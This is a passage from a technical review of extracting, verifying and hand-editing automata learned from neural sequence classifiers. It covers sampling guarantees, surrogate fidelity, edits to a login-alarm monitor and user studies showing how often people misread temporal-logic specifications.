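The error should therefore be squared, and the failure probability should be inside the logarithm. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this formula in their algorithm, but they swap the two parameters in their proof of the guarantee.

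The mistake does not affect the main experiments, because both parameters were 0.0005. It could mislead someone who chose different values and took the sample size from the proof. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the correct formula gives about 1.5 million traces, while the swapped one gives 380. If one trace in a thousand is a violation, a random sample of 380 has about a 68% chance (0.999³⁸⁰) of containing none. The faulty network would then pass the check, although γ = 0.1 is meant to limit the chance of this to 10%.

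Hoeffding's inequality also gives a larger sample size than necessary, because it covers samples with any number of violations, while the program reports success only if it finds none. If the probability of a violation is at least ε, a sample of *n* traces contains none with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls below 0.1 at 2,302 traces when ε = 0.001.

The formula that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use in the learning loop relies on the same idea. After *j* earlier equivalence queries, the sample size is

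(1/ε) × (ln(1/γ) + (*j* + 1) × ln 2)

The ln 2 term is needed because a wrong hypothesis could pass any of the queries by luck. It halves the allowed risk with each query, so the total risk over all queries stays below γ. With ε = 0.0005, each query requires about 1,386 more traces than the one before.

All these probabilities refer to artificial traces. By default, every symbol is equally likely at each step, and the trace ends after each symbol with a fixed probability. Suppose a network for login traces raises a false alarm whenever a trace begins with a particular series of ten events. Fewer than one random trace in 59,000 begins this way, so the network meets the guarantee for ε = 0.0005. But in a real log, the same series could occur every day, for instance because a script produces it.

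Khmelnitsky and colleagues also compared ways of drawing the sample, with a five-minute limit per run. Plain random sampling found violations of 94 properties. Using the current hypothesis to draw traces, so that the sample contained both accepted and rejected ones, found violations of 109 and took less than half the time. A search guided by the network's scores found only 30. The proof of the guarantee covers only plain random sampling. With the hypothesis-based method, ε would refer to a set of traces that changes with each hypothesis and is harder to interpret.

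### Checking whether small changes flip the label

A program can also check whether a network gives a trace the same label after small edits. The traces within a given edit distance of a known trace form a regular language, so the loop can check a property such as "all traces within five edits get the same label". For a network, this check partly replaces the exact search for a nearest counterfactual that Wagner's algorithm performs on an automaton.

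Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on two simple artificial languages and two models of real systems, a communication protocol and a shopping website. On the artificial languages, checking while learning took 15.7 seconds on average. Sampling from the changed traces took 24.0 or 32.5 seconds, depending on the method. All the networks were 100% accurate, and all three methods reported every case as robust, so the experiment compares speed but does not show which method would find a trace that fools the network.

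The paper's definition of robustness is also too weak for long traces. It counts a network as robust if a random trace has a probability below ε of being both within the allowed distance and misclassified, with ε = 0.01 in these tests. With a two-letter alphabet, about 2.4 million traces differ from a given 50-symbol trace in at most five places. A random trace has about a two in a billion chance of being one of them, so a network that misclassified them all would still count as robust. A meaningful guarantee requires sampling only from the nearby traces, as the two sampling methods in the comparison did.

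### How faithful a surrogate is

An automaton extracted without a particular property to check is usually judged by its *fidelity*, the share of test traces on which it agrees with the network. In *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM* (December 2024), Gupta, Qureshi and Longo group an LSTM's internal vectors into clusters and treat each cluster as a state. They tested the method on daily electricity demand data, where the task is to tell colder months from warmer ones.

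The reported fidelity is between 0.48 and 0.59, although their abstract describes it as high. With only two labels, random guessing would agree with the network about half the time. The LSTM itself was correct on 94% to 96% of the test data. A proof about one of these automata would therefore be of little use to someone who relies on the network.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) reports much better agreement and extends extraction to numeric inputs. Transitions in the extracted automata are labelled with intervals of numbers instead of single symbols. The program starts from a prefix tree of recorded runs and merges two states if the network's internal vectors at those states are similar and its outputs agree.

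The researchers tested the method on the Tomita languages, seven simple languages often used as a benchmark, and on a numeric version of each. One numeric rule forbids three negative numbers in a row. After correcting errors in their code, they report 100% fidelity for all seven original languages, with automata of one to four states, and the same for the numeric versions. The numeric rules depend only on whether each number is negative, so two intervals are enough. For other data, the user has to choose the intervals, and if they are too coarse, the method cannot build a faithful automaton. Slimi and colleagues also point out that an extracted automaton may accept traces that the network rejects or, if the sample is too small, reject traces that the network accepts.

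A high fidelity score can mislead if the test leaves out part of the network's behaviour. da Silva and Yovine (2026) demonstrate this in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* with a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. Balanced brackets do not form a regular language, so the researchers represent each sequence as a tree that links each opening bracket to its closing one, and learn an automaton that reads trees. Trees of the right shape correspond exactly to balanced sequences, but the learner also has to label all other trees.

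The researchers compared two policies for answering its membership queries. The "gated" policy, from earlier work, runs the network only on trees of the right shape and returns "no" for all others. The "hybrid" policy also runs the network on trees whose brackets do not balance.

| Policy | States | Membership queries | Unbalanced sequences tried | Of these, accepted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
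| Gated | 2 | 136 | 78 | 33 |
| Hybrid | 53 | 13,594 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

The network accepted 79% of the unbalanced sequences that the hybrid learner tried, some with too many opening brackets and others with too many closing ones. Under the gated policy, the learner never received these answers, and the two-state automaton corresponds exactly to the grammar of balanced brackets. A check of the property "every accepted sequence is balanced" would therefore pass on the automaton, and a user who saw only the automaton would conclude that the network had learned its task perfectly. The 33 accepted sequences in the first row come from a separate test that da Silva and Yovine added to record the answers that the policy withholds.

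The automaton is larger because of the network's behaviour, not because the hybrid policy tends to produce large automata. On 15 languages that accept only balanced sequences, both policies produced the same automata, and none of 24,228 unbalanced sequences was in the target language. On an artificial classifier that accepts every sequence, balanced or not, the gated policy again produced a two-state automaton, while the hybrid policy produced one with 21 states.

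For the transformer, the researchers allowed an error of 5% and a failure probability of 5% because running the network was slow. With these values, the first equivalence query tests only about 74 random trees, so the 53-state automaton may miss some of the network's behaviour.

### The wrong symbols or the wrong property

Even an exact proof about an automaton covers only the symbols it receives, so it does not rule out errors in the code that produces them, such as reading a timeout in the server's log as a failed login. Gupta and colleagues' study produces its symbols by dividing electricity readings into three, five or seven ranges. A property of their automata would concern these ranges, and a small error in a reading near a boundary could change the symbol and therefore the label.

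The property may also differ from what the user meant, because people misread formulas or choose a condition that is too weak. If the property is too strict, the user can often spot the mistake from the witness. Suppose the user wants to check that traces without an alarm never contain two failures in a row, and writes "always (if *f*, then next not *f*)". The program returns the trace *f* as a witness, because "next" is false at the end of a trace. The user sees that a single failure should be allowed and can correct the formula.

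If a property is weaker than the user intended, a faulty monitor can pass the check without producing a witness. For example, a monitor that raised the alarm after any two failures, even with a hundred successes between them, would also pass the check that every trace with an alarm contains at least two failures. A user who meant "two failures in a row" would have to notice the difference by rereading the formula or checking a stricter one.

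## Changing the classifier by hand

The property check on the login monitor returned *ffr*, a trace in which the alarm stays on after a password reset. Suppose the security team decides that a reset should clear the alarm. Because the monitor is an automaton, an engineer can change the rule directly and then check the new rule on traces of every length. Shvo and colleagues offer this kind of editing in DISC but report no experiment on it. The login monitor is small enough to show how an edit can go wrong.

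### Adding a condition or an exception

In DISC, the user writes a new condition as a *criterion automaton*, or as a temporal formula that a program translates into one. The program intersects this automaton with the classifier by forming their product, so the modified classifier accepts only inputs that meet the criterion. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a regulator who forbids a vehicle to speed when children are present. An engineer could add such a rule to a learned automaton without retraining it.

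A product can only remove accepted traces. To add some, the user can form the union with an automaton for the exceptions, or redirect individual transitions. DISC's automaton for the coffee machine K needs such an addition, because it rejects the trace B, H2, K although the agent ends at K. A union with "eventually K" would fix this but discard everything DISC learned, because the automaton already accepts only traces that contain K, and the union would therefore be the two-state rule "K has occurred".

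Redirecting one transition is a smaller change than taking the union. If K leads from state 3 to the accepting state 2, the automaton accepts B, H2, K but still rejects B, restroom, K, which the union would accept.

### Two ways to let a reset clear the alarm

An engineer could make a reset clear the login monitor's alarm by redirecting the *r* transition from state 2 to state 0, which keeps the monitor at three states. Alternatively, the engineer could use DISC's service with the criterion "the trace does not end in *r*", whose automaton has two states. Five of the six state pairs in the product are reachable, since the sixth would require the last event to be both a failure and a reset. Minimisation merges two of the five, leaving four states, because state 0 behaves the same whether or not the last event was a reset. The table shows both results.

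| State | On *f* | On *s* | On *r*, redirected monitor | On *r*, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (alarm) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 (no alarm, product only) | 2 | 2 | – | 3 |

Both monitors now satisfy the property that failed before, that no trace with an alarm ends in a reset, but they treat the event after the reset differently. On *ffrs*, the redirected monitor passes through states 0, 1, 2, 0, 0 and raises no alarm. The product passes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, so the alarm comes back when the user logs in successfully with the new password. The product turns the alarm off only while the last event is a reset, which is probably not what the team wanted.

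The engineer can also obtain the redirected monitor with a product, but only by using a stricter criterion, such as "always (if *r*, then eventually (*f* and next *f*))", which requires two failures in a row at some point after every reset. The product of this criterion with the original monitor has seven reachable pairs, which minimisation reduces to the three states of the redirected monitor. DISC's service can therefore make the intended change if the user thinks of the right criterion.

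### Finding a trace on which two versions differ

A program checks whether two automata are equal by searching their product, which is also called a *difference automaton* because it accepts exactly the traces on which they disagree. For the two edited monitors, a breadth-first search finds the following pairs of states, with the redirected monitor's state first.

| Events read | New pairs reached | Shortest trace to each |
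|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | the empty trace |
| 1 | (1, 1) | *f* |
| 2 | (2, 2) | *ff* |
| 3 | (0, 3) | *ffr* |
| 4 | (1, 2), (0, 2) | *ffrf*, *ffrs* |

The monitors first disagree after four events, on *ffrf* and *ffrs*. No other pairs are reachable. The redirected monitor raises the alarm only in the pair (2, 2), where the product also raises it, so it never raises an alarm that the product does not.

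The two edits give the same verdict on every trace of up to three events, so short tests would not tell them apart. Their verdicts often differ on longer traces. Of the 59,049 possible traces of ten events, the original monitor raises the alarm on 34,089, the product on 23,542 and the redirected monitor on 11,770.

An engineer who sees *ffrs* can decide which version is right without reading either automaton. The learning method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues uses the same idea. It finds two small automata that fit all the examples so far, then gets a label for a trace on which they differ.

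The engineer could also state the intended rule more precisely as "events before a reset do not affect the verdict". *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) expresses such knowledge as *rewrite rules*, which replace part of a trace without changing the verdict. Here the rules are *fr* → *r*, *sr* → *r* and *rr* → *r*. A minimal DFA obeys them if, from every state, both sides of each rule lead to the same state.

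The redirected monitor passes this test, because *r* always leads to state 0. The product fails it, because *fr* leads from state 1 to state 3 while *r* leads from state 1 to state 0. Adding *f* at the start, to reach state 1, and *s* at the end, to separate states 3 and 0, gives *ffrs*, which raises the alarm, and *frs*, which does not. These rules compare pairs of traces, so they can catch an error that a condition on single traces may miss.

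### What the user has to check again

State 2 is no longer absorbing in either version, so a later reset can withdraw an alarm. If another program acts on the first alarm, for instance by locking the account, the reset would not undo that action.

Explanations of earlier decisions can also become wrong. Before the changes, *fff* had two AXps, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Now {2, 3} is the only one, because fixing positions 1 and 2 still allows a reset in third place, which would clear the alarm. Counterfactuals change even more. With the original monitor, removing the alarm from a trace of 21 failures takes ten edits to the trace. After either change to the monitor, adding one reset at the end is enough.

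Some properties still hold after an edit and need no new check. A product accepts only traces that the original accepted, so any condition that every accepted trace met before still holds, but a condition that used to guarantee acceptance may no longer do so. For example, the original monitor raised the alarm on every trace with two failures in a row, but neither new version raises it on *ffr*. A union accepts every trace that the original accepted and possibly more, so a condition that guaranteed acceptance still does, but the added traces may not meet a condition that every accepted trace met before. Redirecting transitions can add some accepted traces and remove others, so the user should repeat every check.

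The edited classifier may also fit the data less well. Shvo and colleagues warn that a modification can make the classifier reject traces labelled as positive, and they advise checking the edited classifier against the dataset. If the login data contain a trace of an attacker who guesses twice and then resets the password, both edited classifiers will miss that attack when the trace ends. A program can run the labelled traces through a difference automaton for the old and new versions to show the engineer which traces the edit affects.

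If a user edits an automaton in DISC without updating its accept and reject rates, the Bayesian step can choose the wrong label. In the earlier example with labels A and B, A wins by 12 to 3 when both automata accept. If an edit to A's automaton lowers its rate of correct acceptances from 60% to 10% and leaves its rate of wrong acceptances at 5%, A's score falls to 2. DISC should now choose B, but with the old rates it would still choose A.

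The new rates may be rough. For most datasets, DISC estimated them from a held-out fifth of the training traces. BatteryLow has 283 traces and at least seven labels, so each label had at most eight held-out traces on average. A single trace can then change an estimated acceptance rate by 12 percentage points or more.

### Repeated edits

Each product can multiply the number of states. Suppose the log records ten other kinds of event, and a user adds ten criteria, each requiring a different one of these events to occur at least once. The automaton for each criterion has two states, but the final product has 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072. Minimisation doesn't reduce this number, because the automaton's state has to record which of the events have already occurred.

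A user can avoid this by keeping the criteria as a list and running them side by side. The monitor and the ten criteria together have only 23 states, and the alarm goes off when all eleven automata accept. A person can read each automaton separately. A program may still have to build the large product for some explanations and property checks.

Minimisation can also remove the states a user knows. In the original monitor, *ffr* ends in state 2 and *s* in state 0. After the product with the stricter criterion is minimised, both traces end in the same state, because what happened before a reset no longer matters. The product with the simpler criterion instead has two states for "two failures in a row have occurred", one with an alarm and one without. Notes such as "state 2 means an attack" may no longer be accurate. A user who wants to undo the edit needs a saved copy of the old automaton,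 because the new one doesn't show which traces the old one accepted.

### Adding the rule before training

The user could instead give the rule to the learner. DISC's integer program accepts extra constraints that express domain knowledge. To require that no accepted trace end in a reset, the user would set the variable δ(*p*, *r*, *q*) to 0 for every state *p* and every accepting state *q*, so that no transition on *r* could lead to an accepting state. The solver would learn the rest of the automaton under this constraint and within the cap on states, whereas taking a product changes a finished automaton and may add states.

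This constraint would conflict with DISC's requirement for an accepting absorbing state, because *r* has to lead from that state back to itself. The solver would find no solution until the user removed that state. Retraining also takes time and requires the labelled traces.

Fica and Otop give their rewrite rules to a learner that asks queries, so that it needs to ask fewer. With the three reset rules, *ffrs*, *frs* and *srs* all reduce to *rs*, so the learner can infer all their labels from one answer. The method substantially reduced the number of queries in their experiments. But the rules have to be correct. If the real system keeps the alarm on after a reset, these rules can prevent the learner from ever finding the right automaton. By contrast, an edit made after training leaves the learned version available for comparison.

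### Putting a known automaton inside a neural network

Some classifiers need a neural network to recognise the symbols, for example in video. In a February 2026 paper with Francesco Argenziano, Umili and Capobianco use DeepDFA to build a known automaton into such a classifier. They write the transition table into the network as fixed matrices of zeros and ones and train only the part that recognises symbols.

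The recognition network outputs a probability for each symbol. DeepDFA follows all the possible transitions and weights them by these probabilities:

new state probabilities = sum over all symbols of P(symbol) × (old state probabilities × the symbol's matrix)

If the login monitor is in state 1 and the recognition network assigns probability 0.8 to a failure and 0.2 to a success, the monitor moves to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 0 with probability 0.2. Each step is differentiable, so training can adjust the network using only the label of the whole sequence.

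This was tested on sequences of handwritten zeros and ones, with 20 rules from the Declare language. Training sequences had at most five images and test sequences had 10 or 15. DeepDFA was more accurate than LSTMs, transformers and other purely neural models, which had to learn both the rule and the digits from the data. It was slightly more accurate than NeSyA, another method that receives the rule in advance.

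Another experiment used surveillance videos in which two people meet, move together or do neither. Nine basic observations, such as "person 1 is walking", could form 2⁹ = 512 symbols, but only 32 combinations make sense. DeepDFA and NeSyA both had an F1 score of 0.85, and the best purely neural model had 0.78, although according to the paper's text no neural model exceeded 0.75. The advantage is uncertain because there were only eight training sequences and three test sequences, and each score is the best result on the test data from three learning rates.

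In principle, a user can edit the rule in such a system by changing a few matrix entries, and the new transitions apply exactly. However, the recognition network may not distinguish symbols that the edited rule treats differently. The original login monitor treats *s* and *r* alike in every state, so training a network only through the monitor's verdicts gives it no signal for telling them apart. Either edit makes the difference matter, so the network would need more training. Umili and Capobianco describe a similar problem in a grid world with a reward only at the end, where the reward alone is not enough to determine which of three symbols the agent saw last.

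### What happens when people make the changes

No published experiment appears to have measured how well people edit a learned automaton. Other researchers have built tools for planning models that are meant for experts without technical training. Shvo and colleagues suggest that these could inspire similar tools for automata.

*Human in the Loop* (Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer, 2017) lets a person intervene while the program is still learning. The learner starts with a prefix tree and repeatedly merges states that seem to behave alike. The user sees a drawing of the current automaton and a ranked list of possible merges, and can choose one, undo the last step, force a merge or add a constraint.

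In their one worked example, the researchers tried to recover a known automaton from 1,000 sequences. Running automatically, the program made two merges with an evidence score of 0 and produced a wrong automaton. When a user set a minimum score of 10, it recovered the correct one. The example shows that a person can stop a bad merge, but the program can also find the correct automaton automatically if the minimum score is suitable. The researchers did not measure how much the interaction helps.

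A language model can answer the learner's questions instead of a person. In the experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot in a grid had to avoid lava, reach a charging tile and dry off before charging if it had got wet. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, received a description of the task and judged individual sequences of tiles with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Allowing "unsure" improved the learned automata, because otherwise the model often guessed. Even with all three rules in the description, the learner needed demonstrations of the task to find a good automaton. When the researchers asked the model for a whole automaton, the result looked random, but newer models may do better.

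There is more evidence on editing other transparent models by hand. *Generalised additive models* give each feature its own curve and add up the scores, so a user can change a prediction by redrawing a curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, an editor for these models, and describes changes that researchers made with a physician. One model predicted that pneumonia patients over 100 had about the same risk of dying as patients 30 years younger. The team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger patients. The editor immediately showed that overall accuracy had fallen by 0.0004, that two of the 28 affected patients were now wrongly classified as high-risk, and that those affected were disproportionately women.

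Seven data scientists then tried the editor on a loan model and disagreed about what to change. In one task, the model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five participants thought the pattern made sense, but two of them removed it anyway, for different reasons. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. GAM Changer keeps a history of all edits and requires users to confirm each one before saving, but according to the paper, this cannot prevent harmful or malicious changes. The study did not measure whether the participants' edits improved the model.

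In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people from a university to write and edit decision-tree rules, for example to predict house prices. They could see each rule's accuracy and had a more accurate rule as a guide, but most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning. They often struggled to raise the accuracy by hand, and some started again after several rounds. The researchers then built CoExplain, which converts a person's rule into an equivalent neural network, improves it by training and turns it back into a tree. In a study with 43 people, those who used CoExplain needed fewer edits and less time than those who edited only by hand.

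Automata may be harder to edit than simple additive models. Changing a curve in an additive model shifts the score by a known amount regardless of the other features, while redirecting one transition in an automaton can change the verdict on every trace that takes it. In the login monitor, redirecting one transition removed about two thirds of the alarms on traces of ten events.

Direct edits can correct more errors than instructions in words. *IDEA* (2026) describes a system that represents a language model's decisions as a set of weighted factors. Experts reviewed 100 wrong predictions and removed irrelevant factors or added missing ones, which corrected 38 of the errors. Giving equivalent feedback in words to a language model that reasons step by step corrected 12. The test covered only wrong predictions, so it does not show how many correct predictions the same edits would have made wrong.

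## Whether people can read the rule

Users have to understand a rule before they can edit it by hand, and much of the research on temporal logic assumes that they do. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim temporal-logic specifications are interpretable. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors, and Siu and colleagues then ran a test themselves.

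### Judging whether a specification guarantees a win

The experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical conditions and time limits to the temporal operators, as in "at every step from 5 to 10, the robot is more than one square from an opponent". The 62 participants saw a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and a specification that restricted the blue team's moves. To win, the blue agents had to bring the flag home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved.

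The participants had to work out in their heads whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, which in terms of automata is an inclusion test. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could obey it, or that it was invalid because some plan that obeyed it would lose.

Participants each judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

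The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem.

People also tended to approve specifications. Their answers were mostly right for valid specifications and mostly wrong for those that allowed a loss. When someone is checking a safety rule, wrongly approving it is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting it. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped checking once they had found one winning plan.

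Thirteen participants were familiar with *formal methods*, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Familiarity was correlated with somewhat higher scores (0.28), but these participants were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were more confident when right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is too little to be useful. A colleague's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a specification is safe, even if the colleague is an expert.

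Older studies of Z, another specification language, had similar results. According to Siu and colleagues, one series of experiments found that trained computer scientists often fell back on habits from everyday language. It also found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In another study, students in a course on specification recognised 89% of the symbols but interpreted only 79% of the logical implications correctly.

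### Drawing examples before answering

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. They criticise six papers, including Camacho and McIlraith's on learning formulas, for claiming interpretability without evidence from human readers. Their own experiment had 55 participants and used a simpler game, in which one agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player.

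Two groups had to draw trajectories that obeyed the specification before they answered. They had to draw three winning trajectories to answer "valid" or one losing trajectory to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program rejected trajectories that broke the specification. A control group answered without drawing anything.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
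| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. The overall average of 65% is not clearly an improvement on the first study's 45%, because guessing would have scored 50% in this study, which had only two possible answers, and 33% in the first.

Without feedback, 34% of the trajectories did not obey the specification. Even correct examples could mislead participants. When a specification allowed a loss, trajectories that obeyed it were more common with wrong answers than with right ones. A participant could draw three valid winning trajectories and still miss the losing one. One participant used a better strategy of imagining a robot trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

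Hurley and colleagues point out that their study lasted a single session and that drawing might help more over a longer course. They also included many complete novices, who would be unlikely to approve a real robot.

### Where people misread temporal logic

These experiments show how often people misjudge a specification, but not what they misunderstand. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied people's misunderstandings of linear temporal logic. They began the project after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice.

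They divided "understanding LTL" into three tasks:

- translating a formula into English, as someone does when reading a specification
- translating an English sentence into a formula
- deciding whether a given trace satisfies a given formula

In the first of four rounds, 90 students wrote questions for each other and answered them, which helped the researchers find difficulties that experts overlook. Later rounds used the most revealing questions. In the last round, students explained their reasoning aloud so the researchers could tell misconceptions from slips.

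| Round | Participants | Errors, formula to English | Errors, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (spring 2021) | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 (summer 2021) | 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 4 (spring 2022) | 11 students | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and classifying single traces was easier than either. In round 2, the researchers found misconceptions in 64 of 513 answers about traces (12%).

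Four kinds of mistake are easy to illustrate with login traces and the delivery robot:

- **Not requiring the second part of "until".** The formula "(not *s*) until *r*" is false of *ff*, because no reset ever occurs. Many people think it is true as long as no success occurs. About half of the students in round 2 and most of those in round 4 made this mistake.
- **Requiring the first part of "until" to stop.** Some people think that "request until delivery" requires the request to end when the delivery happens. The formula allows both at the same step.
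- **Leaving out "always".** The formula "if *f*, then next *s*" restricts only what follows the first event of the trace. To restrict every failure, it needs "always" in front. This was the most common error in writing formulas, and every writing question had at least one answer with it.
- **Putting a condition at the wrong step.** Someone who wants to say "a failure and then a success" may write "*f* and *s*". No login trace satisfies this, because each position holds only one event. The correct version is "*f* and next *s*".

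### "Exactly once"

One of the writing questions asked for a formula that says a red light is on in exactly one state. The equivalent for the login monitor is "the trace contains exactly one reset". A natural attempt is

eventually (*r* and weak next (always not *r*))

This reads like "at some point there is a reset, and after that there are no more". But "eventually" can pick any position, including that of the last reset. Every finite trace with a reset has a last one, so the formula means only "at least one reset". A correct version is

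(not *r*) until (*r* and weak next (always not *r*))

Here "until" allows no reset before the chosen one, so the chosen reset has to be the first as well as the last.

| Trace | Number of resets | Version with "eventually" | Version with "until" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ss* | 0 | false | false |
| *srs* | 1 | true | true |
| *rsr* | 2 | true | false |

Four of the researchers' answers in round 3 contained this error, and so did the answers of 15 students in the other two rounds. Greenman and colleagues also found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. Their questions used infinite traces, where the version with "eventually" allows several resets as long as they stop at some point.

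Over finite traces, the ordinary "next" would also make both formulas false of *sr*. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the catalogue of errors to finite traces.

### Better notation and better teaching

Some mistakes come from the notation, and a tool can prevent them. In Electrum, a language that adds temporal logic to the modelling language Alloy, the word for "next" was "after". Students wrote it between two statements, as in English, but it takes only one. Electrum treated a space between two terms as "and", so it accepted these formulas and gave them the wrong meaning. After Greenman and colleagues reported this, the board that oversees Alloy agreed to count only a line break as "and", so such a formula would cause an error message.

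Correcting mistakes about the logic itself requires teaching. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor, based on the catalogue, that gives learners exercises and adapts to their strengths and weaknesses.

*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game for people who have never seen formal logic. The player is a magician whose spells work only if a temporal formula is true of a trace the player builds turn by turn. The game deliberately does not translate the formulas into English, so players have to learn to read them to win the harder levels.

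However, the game leaves out two of the main sources of error. Its cards do not use "until", and the designers chose formulas for which the end of the trace makes no difference. Bisping and colleagues describe the game as a first contact with logic that needs to be followed by further teaching.

### Reading an automaton as a graph

None of these experiments showed participants an automaton diagram, so the error rates do not directly apply to diagrams. A diagram avoids some of the misconceptions because it has no "until" to misread and shows which state the rule is in at the end of a trace.

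The evidence that people can read such diagrams comes mainly from case studies. Hammerschmidt and colleagues learned an automaton from data on how drivers follow the car in front, then clustered its states and interpreted the loops. In one loop, the driver stays close to the car ahead and alternates between driving slower than it, at the same speed and faster. The researchers recognised this as following at a short distance, and found similar loops for medium and long distances. In another case, a learned automaton could be compared with existing models because of what biologists knew about the yeast cell cycle.

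In these cases, the readers already knew the subject well and were looking for familiar patterns. That is a reasonable use of a diagram, but these cases do not show how often a reader draws a wrong conclusion. Expectations can also mislead, since someone who expects a reset to clear the alarm may overlook that the login monitor's state 2 has no way out.

Shvo and colleagues write that anyone can follow a trace through a DISC diagram, but that the diagrams best suit domain experts. Following a trace corresponds to the easiest of the three tasks Greenman and colleagues tested. Deciding what all accepted traces have in common is closer to the capture-the-flag task, in which even people familiar with formal methods did badly.

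### Does a smaller rule help?

Shvo and colleagues suggest that their five-state malware automaton may be easier to read than the ten-state one, although ten states gave better results. This is plausible because, leaving out arrows marked "otherwise" or "always", the smaller diagram has six labelled arrows and the larger one has more than twice as many. But they did not test readers, so nobody knows how much better a user would understand the smaller, less accurate automaton.

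The STL experiments give little support for relying on size alone. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols in the first study and between 43 and 97 in the second. Neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting significantly predicted whether an answer was right in either study. The first study found a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications, and Siu and colleagues think that other difficulties may have hidden a real effect. Much smaller rules may still be easier to judge, but Greenman and colleagues found misconceptions about formulas as short as "Red until Blue".

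A rule's size also depends on how a tool writes it. A limit on states would exclude the 1,024-state rule about the tenth event from the end, although most people would understand that rule at once if it were written as a sentence.

### Can the services replace reading?

People who favour symbolic models can reasonably reply to these results that a user does not have to read the whole rule, because a program can check a property, return a witness or explain a single decision. The experiments measured how well people read specifications without such programs, which are meant to do that work for them.

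The grid in the follow-up game is finite and the game lasts at most 30 steps, so a program could search for a trajectory that obeys the specification and loses. It could show the participant any such trajectory it found, and if it found none, the specification would be valid. People seem to stop at the first winning plan, but the program would keep searching for a losing one. Hurley and colleagues suggest a similar tool that automatically shows people edge cases.

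But the search works only because someone has already defined what it means to win. Hurley and colleagues chose a clear goal so that every question would have an objectively right answer. They used it as a stand-in for intentions that are much harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

Stating the property is also the task in which people made the most errors. Suppose the security team wants to check that after every reset, the login monitor needs two new failures in a row to raise the alarm. Every trace with an alarm should then satisfy the stricter of the two criteria for editing the monitor:

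always (if *r*, then eventually (*f* and next *f*))

The original monitor violates this property, and *ffr* is a witness. If the user leaves out "always", which is the most common mistake, the formula applies only to a reset at the start of the trace. Every trace with an alarm contains two failures in a row, and if the trace starts with a reset, those failures must come after the reset. The original monitor therefore passes the check, and the user sees no witness that would reveal the mistake.

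Greenman and colleagues warn that a tool won't automatically catch such errors, because the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way. Here, the traces the formula fails to cover are exactly those on which the monitor is wrong.

One remedy is to show the user examples of what the formula allows before running the check. Here *ffr* would be a useful example, since it satisfies the faulty formula but not the intended one. The STL Debugger, described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates examples from a formula so that the person writing it can compare them with the intended meaning and revise the formula. Its developers used it to formalise dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even for people with a background in logic, though this is their own experience rather than the result of a controlled test.

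A witness is probably the easiest thing to read, because it is a single trace and the user has to compare it only with what the system should do, not with a formula. An abductive explanation is shorter than the trace but harder to interpret, because it is a claim about every trace that matches it. People in the STL studies had trouble with this kind of claim. The experiments in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* did not test whether readers draw the right conclusions from explanations.

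Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do not require the user to read or write formulas. They argue that people without training cannot be expected to judge whether a learned formula captures what they want. In their system, the user only labels traces as acceptable or not and, if able, answers questions in ordinary language. The program keeps a set of candidate formulas, picks two that classify some trace differently, and shows that trace to the user, whose label eliminates at least one candidate.

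In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found every target when it compared all the candidates. It started with ten labelled traces and needed fewer than seven more on average. Correct hints in ordinary language reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

These tests used a simulated user that never mislabelled a trace. A person might mislabel one, and because the method discards every formula that conflicts with any label, a single wrong label would permanently remove the intended formula. The program could then end up with a formula that fits all the labels but isn't what the user wanted.
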